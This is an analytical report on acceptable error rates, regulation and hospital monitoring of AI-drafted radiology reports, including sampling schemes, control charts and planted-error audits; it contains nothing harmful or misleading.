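The catch rate can also fall even when radiologists are as careful as before. Suppose 50 drafts are faulty, 30 with an omission and 20 with a false finding. If radiologists catch 30% of the omissions and 70% of the false findings, they correct 23 drafts, or 46%. If the developer then eliminates every false finding, the number of faulty drafts falls by 40%, but the number left uncorrected falls only from 27 to 21, and the catch rate drops to 30%. A developer who first removes the errors that radiologists catch most easily will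 improve the model's score more than it improves its users' signed reports.

### Why one hallucination percentage can't be the limit

Whether a system meets a limit such as "under 5% hallucinations" depends heavily on how hallucination is defined. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, a test of older general-purpose chatbots, 74.4% of the answers contained a fabricated finding, but only 4.6% misidentified the type of scan or the part of the body. If only misidentifications counted as hallucinations, the chatbots would meet the 5% limit. Giving them clinical information lowered the hallucination rate from 83.5% to 67.4%, so the result also depends on what the tester supplies.

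Even with a fixed definition of error, the percentage doesn't measure severity. One model might add a harmless remark about wear in the spine to 6% of its drafts, while another reports a nonexistent pneumothorax in 3%. A 5% limit would approve only the second model.

Omissions and incomplete descriptions also vary in severity. Reviewers at Mayo classed the omission of a small, shrinking effusion as insignificant. They classed a report as critically wrong when it did not mention that a catheter in a large vein had looped back on itself and needed repositioning. Errors about lines and tubes made up 43% of critical errors in the study and 32% of non-critical errors.

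Some people would accept no errors. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of qualitative studies, describes people who thought diagnostic AI should work "flawlessly". Most of the Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* also expected AI not to make mistakes, although they accepted that radiologists do.

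Banning only significant invented findings would be less strict, but it is still unrealistic if the ban covers every false finding. Anyone can misread a shadow on an X-ray, and even the Seoul radiologists reported some lung opacities that CT did not confirm. No sample can prove that a rate is exactly zero, and a model could comply with the ban by describing every patient as normal.

Zero is a reasonable error limit for statements that software can check against the record. A hospital's system has a record of whether the model received an earlier image, so it can block a draft that describes a change since an examination the model was never given. It can also block a draft that reports a measurement nobody took. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* recommends that sonographers make similar checks by hand, confirming every number against the measured record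 and every comparison against the earlier report. Lim and colleagues found a 0.3% rate for AIRead, which suggests models can come close to zero without such a filter.

For other significant errors, the formula can be rearranged to give the highest acceptable rate in the drafts:

*d* = (*h* − *m*) / (1 − *c*)

The next table splits Mayo's 3.0% into two assumed parts and uses the catch rates from the example of 50 faulty drafts.

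| Significant error | Radiologists' own rate | Added by reviewers | Catch rate | Limit for drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 2.0% | 0.25% | 30% | 2.5% |
| False finding | 1.0% | 0.25% | 70% | 2.5% |

The two limits are equal, but the limit on omissions is stricter. Drafts could contain 2.5 times as many false findings as radiologists' reports but only 1.25 times as many omissions, because radiologists are assumed to catch fewer omissions than false findings when they check a draft. A hospital would need its own measurements to set real limits. It should also record omissions as a share of the patients who have each important abnormality.

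Harmless additions mainly waste the radiologist's time, so the limit on them can be much looser. Northwestern's drafts saved an average of 29 seconds per X-ray. If a radiologist takes ten seconds to check and delete an unnecessary remark, three more per draft would use up the saving. Harmless additions still need a limit, because a long list of trivial findings can hide an important one from the treating doctor.

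### One error, many hospitals

A model and a group of radiologists may not be equally safe even if they make every kind of error at the same rate. Two of the Swedish women said that an AI system's mistakes could be catastrophic because they would be systematic, whereas one radiologist who missed a few cancers in a day would do limited damage.

This matters when a patient is examined repeatedly. Suppose a patient with a small lung tumour has three chest X-rays, and each reader misses 30% of such tumours. If three radiologists make unrelated mistakes, all three miss the tumour in 2.7% of patients (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), whereas a single model that always fails on the same kind of tumour misses it all three times in 30%. The real difference is probably smaller, because radiologists also tend to miss the same faint abnormalities and a model's output can vary from one image to the next. But transferring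 the patient to another hospital may not help if that hospital uses the same model.

A model's errors can also cluster in time. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 25% for one month, and the rate was 1% in the other 11, the average for the year would be 3%. A group of radiologists could have the same yearly average, but they are unlikely to all get much worse in the same month.

The reply is that a repeated error is easier to find and fix. Suppose a model misdescribes one type of pacemaker in one X-ray out of every 10,000. A hospital that takes 50,000 X-rays a year would see about five cases, perhaps each read by a different radiologist, and might never connect them. A hundred such hospitals that pooled their corrections would have about 500, and the developer could fix the fault for all of them with one update, which isn't possible with a habit shared by hundreds of radiologists.

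That advantage depends on someone collecting the errors. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* recommends that users document and report the hallucinations they find, but notes that US rules do not require continuous monitoring of AI performance in radiology. The American College of Radiology has started a programme called Assess-AI to help provide this monitoring. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that most approved systems are "locked" and do not change between versions, so a known error will continue until the developer releases a new one. Pooling also won't reveal an omission that radiologists everywhere overlook.

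Holding AI to the same error rate as radiologists is therefore reasonable only where hospitals share the errors they find and can quickly withdraw a faulty version of the software. Elsewhere, the case for a stricter limit is much stronger.

### Patients who wait for a report

Some researchers argue for a looser limit. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standard*, defend accepting lower accuracy from AI than from people, partly because of cost and speed. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* points out that even a modestly accurate system can be valuable if it eases workloads and gives more people access to care. Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that AI need not have a lower error rate than people if it maintains reasonable standards and helps understaffed departments.

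A higher error rate could be acceptable if machine-written drafts let radiologists report more X-rays on time. In an invented example, a department takes 1,000 X-rays, but its radiologists can report only 900 in time to affect treatment. With an error rate of 3.0%, 27 of those reports are wrong. If 12% of the other 100 patients have a significant abnormality, 12 more patients go without a finding they needed, for a total of 39. If drafts let the radiologists report all 1,000 on time, an error rate of 3.5% would affect only 35 patients, and any rate below 3.9% would affect fewer than 39. The radiologists would need to report 11% more X-rays in the same time, which Northwestern's 15.5% time saving would allow.

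The example treats late and wrong reports as equally harmful. This overstates the harm of a delay when the treating doctor can look at the X-ray. It also understates the harm of a wrong report that falsely reassures that doctor. The argument doesn't apply to a department without a backlog, where patients would be exposed to more errors without benefiting from faster reports.

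## Who must check a machine-written report before it is used?

Under American professional guidance, a clinician who could read the images unaided should check every draft. EU law is less specific, and a company in Europe already sells a system that reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Neither the American guidance nor EU law sets a maximum error rate for drafts.

### Which reporting software counts as a medical device

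The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device. Under its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements if a radiologist has already described the findings and the software only proposes a summary for the radiologist to revise. The requirements apply if the software also analyses the image to generate the findings. A tool that writes impressions from dictated findings can therefore reach hospitals without the FDA review that a tool drafting from images needs.

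Some products fall between these two cases. Presto, which HOPPR began selling in June 2026, puts findings from other AI models chosen by a practice into each radiologist's usual template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). The FDA treats a summary of legally marketed detection software's output as ordinary medical information. A tool that only arranges such output might therefore avoid device regulation if it met the agency's other criteria. Its drafts would still leave out anything the underlying models don't look for.

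No product that drafts reports from images appears to have FDA clearance as of early December 2026. In June, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the agency had authorised none and that companies can't sell such tools until it does. In September the FDA cleared a chest X-ray product from DeepHealth built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The product detects and locates suspected abnormalities but does not write reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026).

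The FDA has acted against premature claims of this kind before. RadLogics had clearance for software that helped doctors review chest CTs, but advertised it as a "virtual resident" that would list and describe abnormalities in a report. The FDA sent the company a warning letter, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA hits RadLogics with warning letter*.

### What a Breakthrough designation means

Three companies have announced that their drafting products hold an FDA Breakthrough Device designation.

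| Product | Announced | What the product drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita CXR | March 2026 | Chest X-ray reports |
| Aidoc's First Read | June 2026 | Chest X-ray reports; the designation covers four life-threatening findings |
| Harrison.ai's drafting software | November 2026 | Reports based on current and earlier images, earlier reports and clinical history |

Cognita CXR was reportedly the first generative AI model in radiology to receive the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). The FDA generally can't reveal a designation before it authorises the product, so other companies may hold one they haven't announced.

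The designation gives a company more access to FDA staff while it develops a product. The company can discuss its plans for collecting data, seek agreement on a clinical study's protocol and expect priority when it applies to sell the product. To qualify, the product must offer more effective diagnosis or treatment of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition and meet at least one further criterion. A company can apply for the designation before it submits its evidence for marketing, so the designation doesn't show that the FDA has found the drafts accurate.

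By the end of 2025, the FDA had granted 1,246 breakthrough designations and authorised 185 of those products for marketing, about 15%, according to its *Breakthrough Devices Program* web page. The rest have not necessarily failed, since many may still be in development. Harrison.ai has obtained clearance for two of its four designated products, but *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* describes the drafting software as investigational only.

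Aidoc's designation is also narrower than its product. A chest X-ray report covers far more than four findings, and the FDA has little experience evaluating software with such a wide scope. Companies usually test detection software on one abnormality at a time. A draft can contain any of thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and perhaps a change since the last examination. Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that testing every one would be infeasible. If a company tests only the common or dangerous findings, the results will provide little evidence that the rest of the draft is accurate.

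### How drafts reach patients without clearance

Hospitals can use an investigational product in a research study with approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects people who take part in research. Palmer reports that Radiology Partners' practices and some of Aidoc's customers were already using drafting tools this way in June.

Northwestern's in-house model took a similar route. Huang and colleagues report that a review board approved the study and waived informed consent because collecting the data posed minimal risk, so researchers did not have to ask patients before including their X-rays. A review board considers whether a study treats its participants acceptably, and its approval does not show that the software works. The hospital group at first gave access to a limited set of radiologists, by location and specialty.

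It is also unclear who will check the drafts in a trial at Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut. In June the group planned to start using First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units. Barry Stein, its chief clinical innovation officer, said this would give the tool to clinicians who are probably already the most comfortable looking at X-rays. If he meant emergency physicians, and they act on a draft before a radiologist has read the X-ray, the draft will carry the same risk as a trainee's overnight report.

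### What the American College of Radiology asks of a site

The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is the closest thing to an official American answer on who must check a draft. The American College of Radiology wrote it with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine and approved it in 2026 as the College's first guidance on running AI in an imaging department. It reserves AI output for a "qualified end-user", a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without the AI and has training in the particular model. The College advises practices not to communicate or permanently store AI output until such a person has incorporated it into the normal reporting process.

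The practice parameter also sets out what a site should do for each model:

- A governance group, with at least one qualified physician and no one who has a conflict of interest, decides whether to adopt the model.
- Before testing begins, the site agrees on what performance it will accept. Local experts then test the model on local data.
- The site keeps an inventory that records the model's version, intended purpose, start date, test results, rules for which examinations it receives, and users' training.
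- After adoption, the site monitors performance and uses its peer-review or peer-learning programme to examine any harm that may be related to AI.

For generative models, the College recommends additional oversight, which may include review by an institutional review board, more resources for monitoring, and a legal check.

These steps would catch some of the problems that averages hide. Local testing could show that a model does badly on a hospital's own patients, and recording the model's version would let staff link a rise in errors to an update. But the inventory does not specifically include the unedited drafts, and without them nobody can tell whether the model or the radiologist introduced an error. Tracking how often radiologists override the AI is optional.

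One sentence in the practice parameter could mislead hospitals into thinking the FDA has no authority over foundation models that produce a complete interpretation. It describes these models as "not currently regulated by the FDA", which, read literally, conflicts with the FDA's position that software generating findings from an image is a device. The same sentence states that nobody markets these models for patient care in the United States, so the College probably means that none has gone through FDA authorisation.

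The College's ARCH-AI programme, launched in 2024, recognises sites that manage AI well. A site can now earn this recognition by following the practice parameter, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry*. The College also runs Assess-AI, a national registry that helps sites monitor models after adoption. According to AHRA, an association for imaging managers, Assess-AI belongs to a group of registries that let hospitals compare their results with others'.

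Such a registry works best when the radiologist reaches a conclusion independently of the AI. If the signed report began as the AI's draft, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

### Rules in the EU, Britain and South Korea

In the EU, software that informs diagnosis generally falls into class IIa or higher under the Medical Device Regulation, so an independent body must assess it before sale. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override their output. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

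These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027, but the EU has since moved to postpone it to August 2028. Even then, Article 14 will not require a radiologist to read every image, because the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks and how people use it.

British radiation law more directly requires a person to be involved. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require a recorded clinical evaluation of each patient's exposure, and employers must authorise trained people to carry it out. A hospital can use software to draft the text, but a person is still responsible for evaluating the X-ray or CT. The regulations don't cover MRI or ultrasound, which use no ionising radiation.

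South Korea has gone furthest in writing rules for generative devices. In January 2025, its Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published guidance on approving them, which gives companies such as AIRead's developer a defined process for bringing their products to market. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, which includes medical devices.

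The American and EU rules don't set a specific acceptable error rate. The College tells each site to choose its own measures. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions. The FDA judges each product on its own evidence. Two hospitals could therefore follow the same guidance and accept drafts with very different error rates.

### Normal X-rays with no radiologist

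ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification as a class IIb device in 2022. It screens for chest X-rays with no abnormality and reports as normal those it classifies with high confidence. Radiologists read the rest. At the time of certification, Oxipit said the system had made no clinically relevant errors in its pilot programmes. That claim is hard to assess without knowing who checked the reports and which errors they counted as clinically relevant.

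In a later independent test, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals and compared the results with thoracic radiologists' judgements.

| Measure | ChestLink | Original radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays recognised as abnormal | 99.1% (1,090 of 1,100) | 72.3% |
| Critical X-rays recognised as abnormal | 99.8% (616 of 617) | 93.5% |
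| Normal X-rays recognised as normal | 28.0% (120 of 429) | — |

ChestLink achieves its high sensitivity by leaving most normal X-rays to radiologists. It would have reported 130 of the 1,529 X-rays by itself, and 10 of those 130 reports (7.7%) would have been wrong, including one on a critical X-ray. But nearly three-quarters of the X-rays in this sample were abnormal. If only 12% were abnormal and ChestLink performed equally well, it would report about 247 of every 1,000 by itself and get about one of them wrong (0.4%). A hospital considering such a system needs the error rate for its own mix of normal and abnormal X-rays, because no one will check the reports the system writes by itself.

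ChestLink's task is much easier than drafting a report because it makes only one decision and can abstain, whereas a drafting model has to describe whatever the image shows. ChestLink's results therefore don't support releasing drafts of abnormal X-rays unread.

### Who answers for a signed report

The College's practice parameter places responsibility and liability on both the practice and the physicians who use the AI, but it describes malpractice liability for foundation models as unclear. The College states that its guidance doesn't set a legal standard of care, but courts may still consider it. In an Arizona case that the College cites, a concurring opinion called such guidelines useful in determining what a doctor owed a patient. In Europe, software makers may share the liability under a new product liability directive, which EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put into national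 law.

Many researchers object that a signature settles who is to blame without ensuring that anyone has checked the report. A signature looks the same whether the radiologist spent two minutes on the X-ray or 12 seconds. The radiologist takes the blame for a system they have limited control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

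The FDA has declined to treat radiologists as a sufficient safeguard. Harrison.ai asked the agency to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from review before sale, under certain conditions. The company argued that radiologists would readily detect changes that made the software less safe or effective. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It replied that the true diagnosis may not be known until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, for example, a radiologist often can't tell a correct alert from a false one without a biopsy.

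The agency also had evidence that its own reviews find problems. It looked at every clearance it had granted over several years for one type of detection software and found that it had put each application on hold at some point, partly because of weak testing methods or results, even though many of the companies had obtained clearance for similar software before. The petition concerned detection, diagnosis and triage software, but the argument applies at least as strongly to drafts, which contain many more statements to check.

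Requiring a signature still gives the radiologist a reason to be careful and an injured patient someone to hold responsible. But the threat of blame works poorly against errors that are rarely discovered, and many omissions never are. It also can't help a radiologist see a faint tumour that the draft doesn't mention.

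## How should a hospital sample and review machine-written reports?

A hospital that waits for complaints will hear about few of its faulty drafts. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that staff rarely report problems with medical devices, and therefore suggests that radiologists also write their own reports on a random sample of the X-rays that software has called normal. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use, and note that others have published few practical accounts.

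The programme below is for an imagined department whose model drafts 100,000 chest X-ray reports a year. A radiologist edits and signs each one.

| Step | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Local test before use | 600 past X-rays per major version | Follows the Mayo comparison of drafts and original reports |
| Blind reading of a random sample | 200 a month | Follows blinded re-reading studies; the number is a proposal |
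| Extra review of high-risk reports | 100 a month | Partly follows lung screening; selecting by speed and editing is a proposal |
| Case conference | Monthly | Follows peer learning |
| Planted errors | 100 a year, optional | Follows one mammography study; using them in drafts is a proposal |

### Testing the model before use

The department first runs the model without showing its drafts to radiologists. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends testing on representative local data before use. Here the test covers 600 past X-rays that radiologists reported without drafts. Graders assess the draft and the original report without knowing which is which. The grading also measures the radiologists' own error rate, which the department needs to set a limit.

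Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence of a low error rate. *Evaluation of lung cancer early detection* describes a German lung-screening programme in which two readers assess the first ten scans from every new centre. That may expose a badly configured scanner, but ten scans are too few to establish a low error rate. If a share *p* of reports contain a significant error, the chance of finding none in *n* reports is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1%, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors, so finding none in 300 reports still allows a true rate of about 1%. For larger samples, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/*n*.

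| Reports graded, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

At MAIRA-X's initial critical error rate of 4.6%, a sample of 300 drafts would contain about 14 with critical errors. The rule is therefore most useful for errors that should never happen, such as a comparison with an X-ray the model never received.

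Comparing two error rates takes far more reports:

reports per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Telling 3.0% from 4.6% takes about 2,200 reports per group, while telling 3.0% from 6.0% takes about 750 and telling 3.0% from 3.5% takes about 20,000. These sample sizes hardly depend on how many reports the department produces.

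*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* found a statistically significant gap between 3.0% and 4.6% with only 561 examinations. Three radiologists graded both reports on each examination, which gave 1,683 gradings per source. Extra gradings reduce the noise from graders' differing opinions, but they don't increase the number of patients in the sample.

With 600 X-rays, the department could reliably detect only a large gap, such as 3.0% versus 6.4%, which is enough to reject a bad model. Smaller differences will show up only as the monthly samples accumulate.

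### A random sample, read without the draft

Once the model is in use, software picks 200 of each month's 8,300 or so drafts at random. It includes drafts that the radiologist discarded, since leaving them out would flatter the model. The yearly total is 2,400, or 2.4% of all drafts. Each chosen X-ray then goes through four stages:

1. A radiologist who did not sign the report reads the X-ray with the request form and any earlier images, but without the draft or the signed report, and records the findings.
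2. The software then displays the raw draft and the signed report in random order, without labels. The radiologist grades each one, recording omissions, false findings and content with no source separately.
3. A second radiologist independently does the same.
4. A third radiologist decides any case in which either of the first two reported a significant error.

The first stage matters most because second readers in Wu's meta-analysis found far more major discrepancies when they could not see the first report. Software has to assign the cases and reassign any that a reader skips, as radiologists in Edmonton often did.

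The second grader is needed because radiologists notice different errors. At Mayo, the three reviewers of a report seldom flagged the same error. The senior radiologists who settled the disagreements looked only at cases that someone had already called critical, so their review could lower the error rates but not raise them. To avoid this bias, the third radiologist should also receive some cases that both graders passed, without being told which ones they are.

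A hospital should keep the same mix of graders from month to month. Trainees at Mayo rated more errors as clinically significant than their seniors did, so changing the mix could make it look as if the model had changed.

Grading the draft and the signed report separately gives every figure the department needs. Here is an invented year's result.

| | Signed report sound | Signed report faulty | Total |
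|---|---|---|---|
| Draft sound | 2,278 | 12 | 2,290 |
| Draft faulty | 66 | 44 | 110 |
| Total | 2,344 | 56 | 2,400 |

The model made significant errors in 4.6% of drafts. Radiologists corrected 66 of the 110 faulty drafts, a catch rate of 60% (plus or minus nine percentage points), and introduced errors into 12 sound ones. A department that graded only signed reports would see an error rate of 2.3% and would not know how much that rate depended on radiologists catching the model's errors. The table still omits errors that both graders missed, so the department should use a CT as the reference standard whenever the patient had one soon afterwards.

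### Rare dangers and quick signatures

A random sample contains very few emergencies. Northwestern found 33 urgent, unexpected pneumothoraces in 97,651 X-rays, so a sample of 2,400 would probably include one or none. The department therefore reviews another 100 reports a month, chosen because they are more likely to contain a serious error.

Half of these involve a finding on a list of dangerous ones, such as pneumothorax, free air in the abdomen or a misplaced tube. The software selects X-rays whose draft and signed report disagree about one of these findings. It also selects X-rays followed within 30 days by a CT that showed such a finding, which can reveal emergencies that both the model and the radiologist missed. The German screening programme similarly combines sampling methods, with two readers for every suspicious scan and for a random sample of all scans.

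The other half are reports that a radiologist signed without any edits or unusually fast for that radiologist and type of examination. In one study of drafts, the median time for a normal X-ray was 12 seconds, so a fixed limit of 15 seconds would mostly select ordinary normal reports. Nobody has shown that speed or a lack of edits predicts errors in signed drafts, but the department can test this by comparing the error rate in these reports with the rate in the random sample.

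The extra cases can distort the overall error rate unless the department excludes or weights them. Suppose 20,000 of the year's reports are fast or unedited and 5% of them are wrong, while 2% of the other 80,000 are wrong. The true error rate is 2.6%, but a reviewer who sampled equal numbers from each group and pooled the results without weighting them would get 3.5%.

### What England's lung screening monitors every quarter

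Blind reading is slow, so the department also needs a measure that doesn't depend on graders. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (Babar, Selby and colleagues, 2026) describes one at HLH Imaging Group, which reports about 85% of the CTs in England's lung-cancer screening programme. Every quarter, the company calculates how often each radiologist refers people to a specialist review meeting. The national limits are 7% of scans for lung nodules and 8% for incidental findings.

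The company tracks referrals because only 1–1.5% of scans lead to a cancer diagnosis, so it would take years to judge a radiologist's cancer detection rate. Even referral rates are noisy. For a radiologist who reads 125 scans in a quarter and has a true referral rate of 5%, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 125), or 1.9 percentage points. The company therefore treats a radiologist as an outlier only after two consecutive quarters over the same limit. If chance alone put 5% of radiologists over a limit each quarter, it would put only 0.25% over it two quarters in a row. An expert then re-reads the outlier's last 25 cases of the relevant kind.

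That calculation is valid only if the two quarters are independent. The company has found that a radiologist who reads for a hospital with sicker patients may exceed the limit repeatedly while reporting correctly. The system also has no reference standard, so using it means assuming that radiologists closer to the average make better decisions.

The choice of limit also affects how many radiologists are flagged. None of the 136 radiologists in the 2025–26 analysis exceeded the 7% limit for nodules, but five exceeded 4.5%, which is about two standard deviations above the mean. Babar and colleagues also propose minimum limits, to identify radiologists who may be missing disease. A minimum of 1% for nodules would have flagged one radiologist.

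The company looks for missed findings by having a second radiologist review a random 5% of negative scans, a share it took from the *Yorkshire Lung Screening Trial (YLST)*. The article calls this double reading blinded, but the second radiologist sees the original report. The only blinding is in the panel that considers suspected discrepancies, whose members don't see the second radiologist's opinion or each other's. If the second radiologist also overlooks a nodule, the case never reaches the panel.

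The imagined department can adapt the referral rates by counting how often drafts mention each important finding. If 10% of a month's 8,300 drafts mention an effusion, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so a change to 12% or 8% would stand out immediately. Lower limits are essential because a model that starts omitting findings will mention them less often. Waiting for two bad quarters would be far too slow, since the model would write 50,000 drafts in that time.

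A change in these counts may reflect a change in the patients rather than errors in the drafts. The department can narrow down the cause by also tracking image quality and how often radiologists agree with the model. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues found this combination feasible in a computer-based study, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*.

### Control charts, and why an update restarts the count

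A control chart helps the department tell a real change from chance. It plots the error rate in each month's random sample around a centre line, which is the rate measured when the model was working normally. The control limits are usually three standard deviations either side:

limits = *p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a normal rate (*p*) of 4.6% and 200 drafts a month (*n*), the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points and the upper limit is 9.0%. Therefore, 19 or more faulty drafts in a month trigger an alarm.

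| True error rate | Chance of an alarm in a given month |
|---|---|
| 4.6% (unchanged) | 0.2% |
| 6.0% | 3% |
| 9.2% (doubled) | 48% |

If the error rate doubled, the chart would have an 86% chance of raising an alarm within three months. It would probably take much longer to detect a rise to 6.0%. A warning line at two standard deviations, or 16 faulty drafts, would detect smaller rises sooner but would cause at least one false warning in about one year out of four. A sensible compromise is to investigate after two consecutive warnings. The department should keep a separate chart for signed reports, because the chart for drafts would not show a fall in the catch rate.

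A hospital should restart its error count after every model update, because results from the old version are not evidence about the new one. Suppose graders found errors in 72 of 2,400 drafts from the old version (3.0%) and in 16 of the first 200 from its replacement (8.0%). The combined rate is 3.4%, which would hide the problem for months. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* advises departments to decide in advance which events, such as a major software change, require them to reassess or suspend a tool.

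If the developer updated the model every month, the department would never have more than 200 random gradings of any version. That is enough to reliably distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of about 10%, but not to detect smaller differences. The contract should therefore limit how often the model changes and let the hospital keep using the old version while it tests the new one. Reusing the 600 X-rays from the first local test makes testing quicker, because radiologists have already read them and only the new drafts need grading.

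### What an edit shows

Northwestern's system logs every draft, every signed report and the time spent on each report. Studies of other AI-written medical text show why a department should not treat the amount of editing in these logs as a measure of the drafts' quality.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 encounters in which AI had drafted a clinic note from a recorded conversation. They estimate that in more than 45% of the edited notes, at least one edit added information that the model's inputs did not support. Such an addition may be correct, but the model could not have drawn it from those inputs. Other edits affect only presentation. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians turning paragraphs into lists and removing repetition.

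An edit should count as a correction of the model only if it changes the clinical content and is based on something the model was given. The next table applies this test to the breathless woman's draft report.

| Radiologist's edit | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Adds right lower lobe pneumonia | The model omitted a visible finding |
| Deletes "unchanged from the prior radiograph" | The model invented a comparison |
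| Adds that she choked on food yesterday, after phoning the ward | The model lacked this information |
| Changes "mildly enlarged" to "slightly enlarged" | The radiologist prefers another word |

The distinction also matters to developers who train models on edits. Jeong and colleagues tested this with simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries. Training on all the edits made the models write more unsupported content. Removing the unsupported and purely personal edits beforehand largely prevented this and kept much of the improvement from training.

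An unedited draft is not necessarily correct either. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, which probably reflects personal habits as much as draft quality. The researchers recommend tracking both unedited and heavily edited notes for signs that physicians are becoming less vigilant.

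In a more direct test by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that participants submitted 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors. For a typical error, then, about eight physicians sent the draft as it was, and about six changed something but left the error in place, so a log of edits would have made those six look like careful reviewers.

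### Planting known errors

The random sample contains too few rare, dangerous errors to measure how often radiologists catch them. The department could instead plant errors and see whether radiologists correct them.

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) planted 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, in the normal screening work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six of them later read the same mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed only 12%. The two settings also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a laboratory test of how well radiologists check machine-written drafts would overestimate the share of errors they catch in everyday work.

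Planting an error in a real patient's draft would be indefensible, because the patient could receive the wrong treatment if the radiologist missed it. It is safer to attach an altered draft to an old X-ray with a confirmed diagnosis and a fictitious identity. Evans and colleagues used invented names and numbers and blocked the planted cases from official interpretation. The department's software would also have to reveal that the case is a test as soon as the radiologist signed the report or tried to contact a ward. Planted cases should go only into non-urgent worklists, so that no emergency patient waits behind one.

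All 14 Boston radiologists gave written consent, and an ethics board approved the study. Radiologists in the imagined department would also agree in advance to receive planted cases, without knowing when they would appear. The department should promise not to discipline radiologists for their individual results, and an ethics board should decide whether patients must consent to the use of their old images. Radiologists who expect planted errors may check more carefully, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

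There is little evidence that this extra care is a benefit in itself, so the reason to plant errors is measurement. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports two laboratory experiments in which inserting test cases did not convincingly improve sensitivity over standard double screening.

If the department planted 50 omissions and 50 false findings a year, each catch rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The random sample already gives an overall catch rate with a smaller margin of error and without deception, so the department could reasonably wait until the second year to plant errors, and then plant only those involving dangerous findings.

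### Telling staff and the developer

At a monthly conference, radiologists discuss instructive cases from the samples, including errors that someone caught. They do this to learn what this model tends to get wrong, such as the position of tubes. As in peer learning, nobody receives a score. The conference should take place during working hours. O'Keeffe and colleagues found that 28% of radiologists at the Edmonton practice never looked at the significant discrepancies it put online.

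For each confirmed error, the department sends the developer the images, the draft, the agreed findings and the model version. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of prostate biopsies, suggests reusing a system's mistakes as training examples, but warns against fitting the system too closely to one hospital's data. The department should never send the developer the 600 test X-rays, because a model trained on them would do better on the test without necessarily doing better on new patients.

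### The cost in radiologists' hours

The next table is based on the assumptions that each grader spends five minutes on an X-ray (three reading it and two grading the texts) and that one case in five needs another reader.

| Step | Hours in the first year |
|---|---|
| Local test, two graders | 110 |
| Random sample, two graders | 440 |
| Extra review, one grader | 120 |
| Twelve one-hour conferences, ten radiologists | 120 |
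| Planted errors, including preparation | 30 |
| Total | 820 |

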